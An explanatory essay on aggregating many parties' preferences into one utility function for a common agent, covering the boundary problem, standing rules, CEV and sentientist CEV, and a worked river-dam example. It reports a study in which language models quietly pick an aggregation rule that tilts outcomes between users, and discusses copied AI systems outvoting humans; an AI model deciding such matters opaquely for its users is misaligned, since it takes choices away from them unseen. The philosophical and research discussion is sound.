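# Building one utility function for many parties, and deciding who counts as a party

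## What it means to give many parties one utility function

Several people, groups or states sometimes want one agent to act for all of them. For example, three owners hire a manager for their company, countries along a river set up a joint commission to run it, or a team at work shares one AI assistant. The parties usually want different things, so the agent needs a way to rank its options that takes all of them into account. One way is to give it a single utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Someone builds this function from the numbers that describe what each party wants, and the agent then picks whatever scores highest. Welfare economists, voting theorists and moral philosophers have long studied how to build such a function and whose wants should go into it. AI researchers have taken up these questions because their systems increasingly serve more than one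 person.

The common agent is the agent that serves all the parties at once. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) allow any policy-following system to fill this role, whether it is a company, a robot or an AI service that runs online. The parties it acts for are also called its principals. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating AI agents that belong to different owners, defines a principal as an entity on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. That definition is too narrow here, because people born in 2100 cannot hold anyone to account today, and whether to act for them is one of the questions to settle. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) counts as a possible principal the user, designer or company that delegates a task to an AI system, and also anyone the system merely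 affects. A broad definition is more useful here, so a principal is any person, group or other being on whose behalf the common agent is to act. Deciding whether to include people who are merely affected is a large part of the work.

### Preferences, gambles and utility

A party's preference compares two options. A fishing village, for example, would rather keep its river than have a dam. If the village can compare any two options on a finite list, and its preferences never run in a circle, we can number the options so that the village always prefers the higher number. These numbers only record an order, which is not enough for an agent that faces risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one coin toss leads to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better.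 Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

Preferences over gambles solve this problem. In the same entry, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale between the other two, we can vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she likes it exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we score Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok scores 0.75. This is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

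John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms. As Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem, there is then a function U such that the person prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when U(p) > U(q), where

U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

for a gamble that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Any function aU + b, with a positive, does the job equally well, and no other function does. The traveller's numbers could just as well be 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, which is 4U + 1. Her preferences therefore fix her utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit.

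Two travellers can have exactly the same preferences over holidays, and over lotteries between them, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it the least bad option. Preferences alone therefore can't determine whether sending one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok does more good in total than the reverse. Adding one party's utility of 0.6 to another's 0.3 requires a further assumption about how their utilities compare.

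The axioms are also open to doubt, especially for public choices. One axiom requires that a party can compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether a person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A government choosing between a school and a clinic has to make a comparison like this, even if its citizens have no settled view.

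An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no party can do better without another doing worse, which can be judged without comparing utilities between people. If two people both like cake, throwing half of it away is not Pareto-optimal, but splitting it evenly is, and so is giving it all to one of them. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak test of fairness. It still narrows down what a sensible common agent looks like, because a theorem of John Harsanyi's links it to maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities when they agree on the probabilities.

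Researchers who study shared AI assistants write the task down in the same form. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, have one assistant serve N users by choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

subject to rules about who may see what and whose orders take precedence. The number w that multiplies a party's utility is its weight, and Yang and colleagues describe the weights as "externally specified". For their tests they fixed them by hand. A chief executive's instruction overrode an engineer's in one scenario, and in another every attendee counted equally while the assistant looked for a meeting time. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work, which is reasonable for people building a benchmark. (The 26 language models they tested had enough trouble as it was: even leading ones often failed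 to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted.) But nothing inside the formula settles who the N users are, where their utilities came from or how large each weight ought to be.

### Choices that come before the first vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides what the formula leaves open into three decisions. Standing concerns who or what belongs to the group whose values the agent will follow. Measurement concerns how to find out what each member values, and aggregation concerns how to combine the results into one view that can guide behaviour.

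Self-driving cars illustrate the problems of standing, measurement and aggregation. A car that learns how to drive from its occupants gives no standing to anyone outside it, and may drive faster and pollute more as a result. Baum cites a study that found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on the programming. Measurement matters if the occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving record and her questionnaire answers conflict, and either could reflect her true view, so the car's driving depends on which measure is used. Aggregation is hard when one person wants an absolute ban on heavy pollution, another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, and neither will accept any trade-off. Treating both demands as infinitely strong makes it impossible to compute a sum, while capping them misstates what both people believe.

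Baum thinks the designers cannot hand these questions to the process itself and let the parties, or a clever enough AI, work out who counts. People can vote on who should vote, but whoever set up the process has already picked the voters for that question. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Adding an earlier round to decide who may vote on the franchise does not solve the problem, because that round needs voters too. The same problem arises for measurement and aggregation. A group that wants to choose its voting rule by vote must count those votes by some rule.

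The regress argument seems sound, but it shows only that the result depends on the starting group. Some starting groups may still be better than others, and a bad one can be corrected from within, as in the suffrage case, where the electorate enlarged itself. Until that happens, everyone outside the group must rely on the goodwill of those inside. Women could march and argue for inclusion, but livestock and unborn people cannot, which is a reason to worry more about whether the initial list includes them.

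Baum aims the argument at proposals to draw an AI's ethics from society's views. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that a very capable AI should do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer. Some people like such proposals because they spare AI designers from making ethical choices, but designers still make those choices when they settle standing, measurement and aggregation. Others like them because it is unfair for a few programmers to impose their values on everybody. Baum's argument weakens this second reason less than his conclusion suggests. He grants that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose, and the reduction may be worth a lot, since a designer who picks the voters still leaves most of the outcome open, far more than one who writes in the ethics directly. Designers who write in the ethics also have to settle standing.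 As Baum points out, a utilitarian designer who tells the machine to maximise welfare must still decide whether the welfare of future generations counts.

A related complaint is that the choices tend to be hidden. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot replace moral judgement and only moves it elsewhere, often opaquely. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, found something like this on a small scale. Suppose two diners rate one restaurant 10 and 4 and another 6 and 6. Adding the ratings favours the first restaurant, 14 to 12, but a rule that considers only the less satisfied diner favours the second, 6 to 4. Du built 1,200 cases of this type, half from random ratings and half from real film ratings. Each had two users and five options, and Du asked three language models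 for a joint recommendation.

When the request left open who should choose the rule for combining the ratings, the models named a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to choose the rule themselves, the models held back in all but one of 3,600 responses and asked how to combine the ratings. When the users handed the choice over, the models named an option every time. In a separate check, all three models applied either rule correctly when instructed to, so inability does not explain the results. Without an instruction, however, they differed in how often they chose the option that each rule favours, so whoever picked the model also tilted the outcome between the two diners, probably without knowing it. The cases are tiny and Du is a single author, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, people who "let the AI figure it out" will get an answer,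 and that answer may depend on which AI they use.

### Standing without a seat

In law, standing is the right to bring a case or take part in one. Baum uses the word differently, to mean that a party's values go into the process, whether or not the party ever appears. Here, standing means having one's preferences counted when someone builds the common utility function, and a seat means the right to take part in the negotiation, in person or through a representative.

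Cost-benefit analysts, who add up the gains and losses of public projects, long ago encountered the difference between having a seat in a decision and being counted in it. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) lists several ways to give a person or other entity standing: it can take part in the decision; analysts can count its preferences, if it has meaningful ones, or its welfare, if it cannot express any; or others whom it did not choose can represent it. Taking part or being represented, even by an unwelcome representative, gives it a seat. Analysts can also count an entity that has no seat. For example, they can include a toddler's asthma among the losses from a new road without inviting the toddler to the meeting, but then the toddler has no one to object if they get the asthma wrong.

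The hard cases in deciding whose costs and benefits count have included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, finds that the common formula of adding up impacts "to whomsoever they accrue" becomes more complicated once one asks who counts, and which of their preferences count. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, report that most government agencies still give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance on whose costs and benefits to include. Analysts have to produce a total anyway, so in practice they decide who has standing.

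### Three parties and a river

In an invented example, a common agent must choose whether to build a dam, dig a canal or leave a river alone. A town, a farm district and a fishing village lie along the river. The town and the farm district have negotiators, but the village does not.

| Party | People | Dam | Canal | River left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 6,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Farm district | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
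| Fishing village (no negotiator) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row has its own scale, with 1 for the party's favourite option and 0 for its least favourite. The number in between comes from a gamble, as with the trip to Bangkok. The town is indifferent between the canal and a gamble with a 60% chance of the dam and a 40% chance that nobody touches the river. A 1 may stand for very different stakes in the village's row and the town's. The 6,000 townspeople also want different things, so combining their preferences into one row is a smaller problem of the same kind. All three options are Pareto-optimal because each is some party's favourite, and the agent's choice will depend on whom it counts and how.

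Someone must first decide which beings count as parties, including the village and perhaps its grandchildren and the fish. Someone must then check the claims of people who say they speak for the town or the farmers, and count the population behind each claim. Parties with no negotiator need some other arrangement. It makes sense only after these steps to measure what each party wants and put the measurements on a common scale, so that the agent can add them with suitable weights. Parties who want a say in the terms may prefer to bargain, and then much depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. With either method, the town and the village may disagree about what a dam would do to the fish, and one party may want something done to another that no weighting should permit. Once the agent is at work, someone still has to check whom it counted, how it counted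 them and what resulted.

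## Deciding who counts as a party

Suppose the town and the farm district vote on whether to admit the village to the river talks. If the villagers vote too, someone has already admitted them. This is Baum's regress about who votes on who votes. Frederick Whelan had raised it for democracies in general in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983), and political theorists call it the boundary problem after his essay.

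Political borders have depended on who counts as a party. In the general election of 1918, Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent republic, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. Unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, won most of the seats in the six north-eastern counties that later became Northern Ireland. The result therefore depended on whether the electorate was the whole island or the six counties alone. Another vote could not settle which electorate counted, because its organisers would first have had to decide which area's voters to include.

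Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, treats choosing an electorate as a step that must come before any democracy can begin. Many theorists skip this step and, as Fung and Gray observe, presume a fixed set of citizens living in a fixed territory, usually a sovereign state. This works tolerably for elections because states already exist and keep registers. A river commission that spans two countries, or an AI service with users in forty, has no such register.

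Whelan's argument rules out deciding who counts as a party purely by vote. The designers of a common agent can still give reasons for a rule of inclusion, and outsiders can criticise those reasons.

### Rules for letting parties in

The most popular rule counts everyone the decision affects as a party. It explains why leaving out the village looks wrong, because the dam would take away the villagers' living. It also includes people across a border, whose interests may suffer badly from the decision even though, as Fung and Gray describe it, the state gives them no democratic way to take part.

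The rule is hard to limit because who is affected depends on what the group decides. A city 200 kilometres downstream loses water if the dam is built, but loses nothing if the agent leaves the river alone. If only those the outcome actually affects may take part, the group must know the outcome before it can list the participants, but it needs that list to reach the outcome. Goodin therefore proposes admitting everyone whom some possible outcome might affect. But the choice of options affects people too. The villagers lose if the organisers never put a fish ladder on the agenda. Once we consider every possible agenda, almost anyone on earth might gain or lose from something the group could decide. Goodin concludes that, in principle, virtually everyone everywhere should have a vote on virtually everything.

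In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin still holds that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who gets a vote, though there would be limits on what people may vote about. In *Global democracy* (2010), he notes that politicians dismiss a vote for all affected people as wildly unrealistic, and replies that mass voting came late within countries too, after steps that restrained the sovereign's arbitrary power and made the sovereign accountable. By analogy, a common agent could owe outsiders some restraint and an explanation long before it gave their wishes full weight.

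Another way to make the rule manageable is to include everyone but give them unequal influence. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the rule allows or even requires this. One scheme they discuss would weight each person's vote on a decision by how much it affects her relative to others. Another, from Goodin and Tanasoca, would give everyone the same total voting power to distribute across decisions as they please. A shopkeeper in Peru would have a negligible vote on the river under the first scheme, and no reason to use her votes on it under the second.

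Including too many people does less damage when an agent adds utilities than it does in an election. If the shopkeeper does not care about the river, she gives all three options the same number, so counting her raises the three totals equally and does not change their ranking. But if she has a slight preference and the designers stretch everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, as in the river table, her preference would count as much as a fisherman's livelihood. So Goodin's conclusion is less absurd for a common agent than for a parliament, as long as the agent uses a scale on which small stakes produce small differences in utility.

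A narrower rule admits everyone who is subject to the decision, meaning everyone the decision-maker can command and coerce. A new café that takes half of an old one's customers affects the old owner but gives her no orders, and few people think she should have a vote on whether it opens. She has a stronger claim to a say in the decisions of a government that can fine or jail her. Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) applies this reasoning to borders. Abizadeh argues that a state that keeps foreigners out by force is coercing them, so they too have a claim to a say in its border policy, and the democratic public has no natural boundary. David Miller replied that closing a border isn't coercion, because it only stops people from doing one thing and leaves their other options open. Even if Miller is right about borders, a rule covering everyone bound by the laws would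 still include foreigners abroad, as Goodin points out. For example, a country that forbids people anywhere to forge its banknotes has made a law for the whole world.

The subjection rule also leaves out people it should probably include. If the fishing village lies across a border, the river commission can destroy its catch without giving anyone there an order. The villagers would not count as parties under this rule, although they stand to lose more than many of the townspeople who would.

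A rule that counts contributors as parties rewards people for their effort and gives them a reason to keep it up. The slogan "No taxation without representation" fits this rule, although Baum quotes it for the broader idea that people should have a say in whatever affects them. But the ability to contribute depends on what a person already has, so the rule favours the rich and leaves out infants and the very ill. In the river case, the town and the farm district pay for the dam, while the village pays nothing and loses its fish. Paying for a project seems a good reason to share in its benefits, but a poor reason to be the only one consulted about its harms.

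Some negotiators would admit everyone who can block the project or retaliate afterwards. Peace talks often include armed groups for this reason, since a settlement that ignores them may not last. The objection is that this rewards the capacity to do harm. The villagers would become a party if they found a lawyer who could hold up the dam in court for five years, and would stop being one if she retired, even though they would need the river as much as before. A group that knows the rule also has a reason to acquire the means to do harm.

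The widest rule counts every sentient being as a party, meaning any being with experiences that feel good or bad to it. A calf in pain has something to lose from its own point of view, and it is hard to explain why its species should matter when a person's sex does not. The rule also covers infants without a special provision. Its difficulty is that very numerous animals could outweigh people. By a common estimate there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human being. Even if we put the chance that an ant is sentient at one in a thousand and reduce its weight to match, ants still outweigh us 2,500 to one. Anyone who adopts the rule therefore has to say how much an ant's interests weigh beside a person's, which is about as hard as deciding whether to count the ant at all.

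### Having a stake and having leverage

People who defend these rules are often answering different questions. Someone who asks which agreement will hold has to consider a bank that could refuse to finance the dam, even if its only interest in the river is its fee. An infant has no such leverage, but anyone asking whom the agent ought to serve should consider the infant too, because it has a great deal at stake.

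Most adults in a working democracy have both a stake and some power, so the two questions have the same answer for them and the difference is easy to miss. The answers differ for the village, for livestock and for anyone born after the talks end. The powerful may care about the weak and protect them. The weak may then be treated generously, but according to what others want for them, and their own preferences are still not in the sum.

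An argument based on bargaining power can show at most that pressing the claims of the weak would break up the agreement, not that the weak have no claim. That can be a serious reason not to press those claims, since the weak may be even worse off without the agreement. But this reason is tactical, so it changes with the balance of power.

### CEV and its starting group

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a useful case because its inventor has had to defend his choice of parties in detail. The idea begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend gives him box B, since he would have asked for it had he known. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very capable AI do this for everyone at once. The AI would model each person's mind and estimate what they would want if they knew more, had thought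 longer and had the character they wish they had. It would also estimate how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".

The AI would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave matters open where they do not. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might block a minor, muddled wish of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. The extrapolated wishes could also change the procedure itself, including who counts as a party. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

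For the first round, Yudkowsky chose human beings as they exist today. His two main reasons in 2004 were that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anybody else, and that people alive now should have no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build such an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He would want them to include the whole world in their extrapolation, and they would want the same from him, since neither side could persuade the other to extrapolate only its own people. Each side should therefore follow the advice it would give the other and include everyone.

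He made the argument more explicit in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He describes "the people who are still alive" as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a station might both go to the clock for this reason. Alice would like the AI to follow her own extrapolated wishes, but she cannot give Carol and Dennis a reason to prefer hers to Bob's. They can all accept an AI that follows everyone's extrapolated wishes.

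Yudkowsky has three replies to those who would add mammals to the list. First, people might be wrong that mammals deserve a vote, and including them would then make the mistake permanent. If people are right, the extrapolated humans will notice and look after animals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want appalling things, such as to rule as gods over other suffering animals. Third, not every human cares about animals, so in a version of CEV that works like a parliament, those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

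He concedes that the worries about mistakes and about appalling wishes would equally allow the people who build the AI to extrapolate only themselves. They too might be wrong to include everyone else, and everyone else's wishes might contain some horror. So the argument has to rest on the remaining reply, which is an unusually frank statement of the leverage rule. Other humans sponsor the project or let it go ahead, and they may get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. Nonhuman mammals do none of this. The dead get similar treatment, since someone like the physicist Leo Szilard cannot complain that the AI left him out.

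A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that living humans are the obvious group for people to agree on. A rich person might propose weights that follow present influence, an old-fashioned person might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a third might prefer to include every creature whose wishes we could plausibly extrapolate. The commenter also argued that equal shares could work against the proposal's aim of avoiding conflict. If the aim is to keep people cooperating, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to stop the project.

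I expect a defender of CEV to answthat the gains will be so large that nobody needs to fight over shares. The commenter anticipated this, and thought it true of people who only want happy, normal lives but false of those who care how the rest of the world goes. The commenter's objection looks sound. Bargaining power alone would not give each living person an equal share. Equality has to come from a moral premise, and Yudkowsky's is that the builders should try not to be jerks. Once he relies on that premise, however, critics can ask why it applies only to humans.

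### Moret's case for counting every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. With enough time and knowledge, men might come to give women's interests full weight. But there is a fair chance that they would not, and women would be harmed, so hardly anyone would accept the scheme if a version covering everybody were available. Moret thinks a version limited to humans exposes animals, and any digital minds that can suffer, to the same risk. The risk is probably greater for them, since people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already run factory farms for a slight gain in taste.

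Arbital's list of humans who have no leverage includes very young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and patients frozen in the hope of reviving them. None of them can vote for or against the project, but Yudkowsky includes them and thinks it would be jerkish not to. Moret replies that if it is unfair to leave out children, people who have never heard of AI and people with severe disabilities, it is also unfair to leave out sentient non-humans. A rule that consistently admitted only those able to object would exclude all of these groups.

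Yudkowsky has other reasons for including powerless humans. They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and a boundary around all living humans is simple. The first reason also applies to many cows. The second depends on the relatives' power, so it fails for an orphan whom nobody would miss, though few people would want to exclude an orphan. Moret rejects the third because extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. I think he dismisses it too quickly, because simplicity helps people agree. "All living humans" is easier to agree on than "everything with a fair chance of being sentient", when biologists still disagree about fish. But that only makes the human boundary convenient, and doesn't give an infant a better claim than a calf.

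Moret's own proposal is sentientist CEV, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He argues that sentience need not be certain, because even a chance of harming a being is a reason not to take the risk. He defines the group as all present and future sentient beings, but the AI adds future ones only when they come into existence, so at any moment it serves only those who exist then.

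This design closes a loophole. If the AI instead tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could score well by creating vast numbers of digital minds with wishes that are easy to grant. Under Moret's version, the beings who already exist decide which new minds to create, knowing that each newcomer will have a say. However, future people get less protection than the definition seems to provide. If the AI considers a decision this year that would ruin the year 2150, it weighs only the wishes of those alive this year. People alive in 2150 will count fully then, but the damage may already be irreversible.

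Extrapolated predators might want violent things. Moret answers that their victims would be in the sum too, and that the wish not to suffer terribly is about the strongest a being can have. This is reassuring when the victims are many, but less so when the interests of a small population conflict with those of a huge one, since a slight gain to each of a trillion beings could outweigh everything that eight billion people have to lose. CEV for humans puts human minorities at the same risk, but including insects in the base makes the imbalance far larger.

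Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for the wider base, which other reasons may outweigh, and he gives some of those himself. An AI that values digital minds might create great numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering. A mistake that reversed the AI's goal would be worse the more beings the goal covered. And people who strongly prefer the human-only version might react so badly to the wider one that animals end up with less than before. This last reason is Yudkowsky's argument again, but it is more convincing here as a warning about tactics.

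Both sides also worry about making an irreversible mistake. Yudkowsky fears including animals in the base permanently, and thinks humans can always admit them later. Moret fears that humans never will. A small group can grow more easily than a large one can shrink, because members rarely vote themselves out. But humans, who would decide whether to admit animals, have so far treated farm animals badly. If we were confident that extrapolation made people kind, starting with humans alone would do animals very little harm. We can't yet be confident of that, because nobody has ever carried out such an extrapolation.

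### Children, future people, the malicious and machines

Baum discusses several groups that most lists treat vaguely or wrongly. Children are one of them, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Elections leave children out because they lack the judgement to choose a candidate. This is a reason to deny them a seat, but they could still have standing through a guardian. Baum thinks leaving children out may do little harm as long as their parents count. It would still tilt the result on some questions. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay, bisexual and transgender people, which would matter for a robot that polices behaviour in public.

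Counting a child as a party also leaves open which wishes to count. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old does not want to become an adult; her parents want that for her. An AI that extrapolated and followed only the infant's own wishes might turn her into a kind of super-infant. Yudkowsky prefers to let humanity's combined wishes govern such cases, so that infants count as parties but other people largely decide how they grow up. Most parents would agree, though being a party would then give an infant much less control than it gives an adult.

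People not yet born are in a worse position than children, because parents' concern fades over the generations. Baum notes that people typically value future gains and losses less than present ones, and that the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. An AI that counts only the living might use up resources that far more people would need later. However, Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people several generations from now, except descendants close enough for our ordinary concern to cover, so the all-affected rule does not require us to involve them.

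What philosophers call the non-identity problem makes the claim less strange. A big decision such as building a dam changes who moves where, who meets whom and when they have children, so in two hundred years an entirely different set of people is alive. Those people cannot complain that the dam made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. If "affecting" someone means making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, Tännsjö has a point. But by the same reasoning, burying leaky nuclear waste harms nobody in the year 2300. It seems more sensible to reject that definition of "affecting" than to accept this conclusion, and rejecting it means future people can again have a claim.

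The question of who counts is harder for beings who might never exist. Baum gives the example of "posthumans", people whom technology has altered so much that they form a new kind of being. If today's humans would rather stay as they are, an AI that serves only them might prevent posthumans from ever existing. Giving posthumans standing would mean weighing their wish to exist against our wish to remain human. I find it hard to see how a merely possible being can have a claim to exist, and if it can, there is no limit to how many beings have such a claim.

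People who want terrible things could be excluded, much as some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals. But somebody would have to define who is too violent or cruel to count, and Baum, citing Michel Foucault's history of madness, notes that ideas of mental illness have changed a great deal over time. Anyone who wanted to exclude their rivals would also be tempted to abuse the definition. A gentler approach, discussed in a later section, is to count the person but refuse to act on the malicious preference.

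Yudkowsky faced this problem on a larger scale. In 2004 he conceded that perhaps only a fifth of humanity is nice at heart, and that the rest might vote to let people torture innocent minds on their own computers. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rig the process against it, though he would let the programmers, or a judge of their choosing, switch the AI off. In the Arbital version, the AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. It then extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses those to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the first extrapolation without the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the new result fails the same test, the AI shuts down.

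This may be a wise precaution, but it gives contributors a veto in addition to the standing that every living person has. A yes-or-no vote gives them far less control than writing the AI's goals would, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that the builders deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

AI systems may themselves one day have a claim to be counted as parties. Baum cites Hubbard's proposal to grant legal standing to an AI that has complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum suggests that the bar for moral standing should be lower, since having one's values counted does not require being able to cope with a court. He also cites Yampolskiy, who would avoid the question by never building machines that deserve standing. Including AIs is especially difficult because anyone with enough computers can copy an AI in large numbers,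 and human voters could soon become a small minority.

Baum compares excluding AIs for fear of being outvoted to apartheid, under which a white minority in South Africa denied the vote to a black majority. Baum is right that this fear is a bad reason to deny others the vote, but the comparison leaves out that AIs, unlike people, could be copied by the million in an afternoon. Moret's rule, under which existing members decide which new minds are created, handles this problem better because it applies before the copies exist and have claims of their own. It works only if nobody else can run copies without permission.

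### What the village changes

Membership can decide the outcome even when the method of adding up stays fixed. In the river example, suppose the agent multiplies each party's numbers by its population and adds the results. This treats the step from 0 to 1 as equally important for every person, which is only an assumption so far. With all three parties included, the totals are:

- dam: 6,000 × 1 + 3,000 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0 = 6,900
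- canal: 6,000 × 0.6 + 3,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 7,100
- river left alone: 6,000 × 0 + 3,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

The canal wins. Removing the village takes 500 points from the canal and none from the dam, so the dam wins by 6,900 to 6,600. Other decisions about who counts as a party also affect the result. The third row below adds 600 copies of an AI system that share the town's preferences, and the last adds 20,000 fish, assuming that a fish ranks the options as the villagers do.

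| Who counts | Dam | Canal | River left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town and farm district | **6,900** | 6,600 | 0 |
| Town, farm district and village | 6,900 | **7,100** | 1,000 |
| The same, plus 600 AI copies | **7,500** | 7,460 | 1,000 |
| Town, farm district, village and 20,000 fish | 6,900 | 17,100 | **21,000** |

With more than 500 copies, the dam wins again, and with more than 12,200 fish, the river is left as it is. Nobody in the town, the farms or the village has changed their mind in any of these cases. But some exclusions don't change the result. If a quarter of the people in each place are children who share their parents' preferences, leaving out all the children shrinks every total by a quarter, and the canal still wins.

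The village might also get the canal without standing, if the townspeople cared enough about the villagers. If they felt sorry for them and rated the canal at 0.66 instead of 0.6, the canal would win by 6,960 to 6,900, counting only the town and the farmers. Yudkowsky hopes animals will be protected this way, through the concern of those who do count. At 0.64 the dam would win, so the fate of the village's river would depend on a few hundredths of a point in the townspeople's rating.

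If the village has standing, whether it gets the canal depends on its own size instead. Each villager adds half a point to the canal's total, which is 300 points behind, so the village changes the result only if it has more than 600 people. If it had 550 people and its spokesman reported 1,000, it would get a canal that it would not have got with an honest count.

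## Checking claims to speak for a population, and counting that population

Suppose a man arrives at the river talks and says he speaks for the fishing village and its 1,000 people. This is a representation claim, a statement that one speaks for a certain population. The convener, who organises the talks, has to find out whether the villagers want him as their spokesman and whether there are 1,000 of them. She has to check this even if a rule of inclusion counts the villagers as a party, because the rule doesn't establish whether his claim is true.

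An elected mayor is an easier case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes authorisation, the process by which someone gains the capacity to act for others, from accountability, which is how they answer to those people afterwards. An election provides both, because voters choose the mayor and can vote her out. The man from the village may have neither, or he may have both in another form, such as a meeting on the beach that chose him and can replace him.

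Accountability often means punishment, but according to the entry, Jane Mansbridge draws attention to an older sense in which representatives explain what they did and why. She argues that if people can pick a representative who already wants what they want, choosing carefully helps them more than monitoring closely. A fisherman who would lose his own living to the dam needs less watching than a hired lawyer. He should still report back, since the town might offer him a job on the dam.

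Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list other constraints on representatives whom nobody can vote out. A superior can dismiss them, another organisation can supervise them, a funder can withhold money, a court can punish them, customers or investors can leave, peers can criticise their work, and their reputation can suffer. Only some of these constraints give power to the people represented. For example, a funder who stops paying a village's spokesman may be protecting the villagers from him or silencing him.

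### Claims, audiences and self-appointed spokesmen

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) starts from the claim to represent someone, rather than from elections, and divides that claim into five parts. A maker presents to an audience a subject who stands for an object, which relates to a referent. In the river case, a newspaper (the maker) might present the mayor (the subject) to the convener (the audience) as speaking for a growing town that needs cheap power (the object). The referent is the 6,000 people who actually live there. The maker and the subject are often the same person.

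The difference between the object (a picture of a group) and the referent (the group itself) matters a good deal to a common agent. For example, "a growing town that needs cheap power" is a picture of 6,000 people, some of whom like to fish. Saward compares this difference to the one between a Rembrandt self-portrait and Rembrandt. If a spokesman supplies the row of numbers for his party, those numbers also reflect his picture of the party, and a convener who accepts him as spokesman without further checks accepts that picture too.

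The people a claim portrays can reject the portrait, asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" Saward calls this reading back. In the British general election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but much of the public did not vote as if it agreed. A claim can also silence people, because once the convener has a spokesman for the village, she may stop asking the villagers anything. But the villagers now appear in the talks as a named group, which gives them something to object to.

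Saward meant this scheme to explain how claims work, so it doesn't separate good claims from bad ones. He offers a test in later work, which he sums up in *Making Representations*. Under this test, a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. A sensible condition is that people can refuse safely. For example, if the spokesman owns every boat in the village, a show of hands in front of him is weak evidence that the villagers accept his claim, because they may be afraid to object.

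Andrew Rehfeld's *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006) defines representation without requiring legitimacy. For Rehfeld, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one, so a dictator's ambassador represents his country because other governments treat him as its representative. This seems right as an account of how people are admitted to a negotiation. Here the convener is the audience. Her acceptance makes the man a representative, so she cannot later cite his participation as evidence that he deserves to take part.

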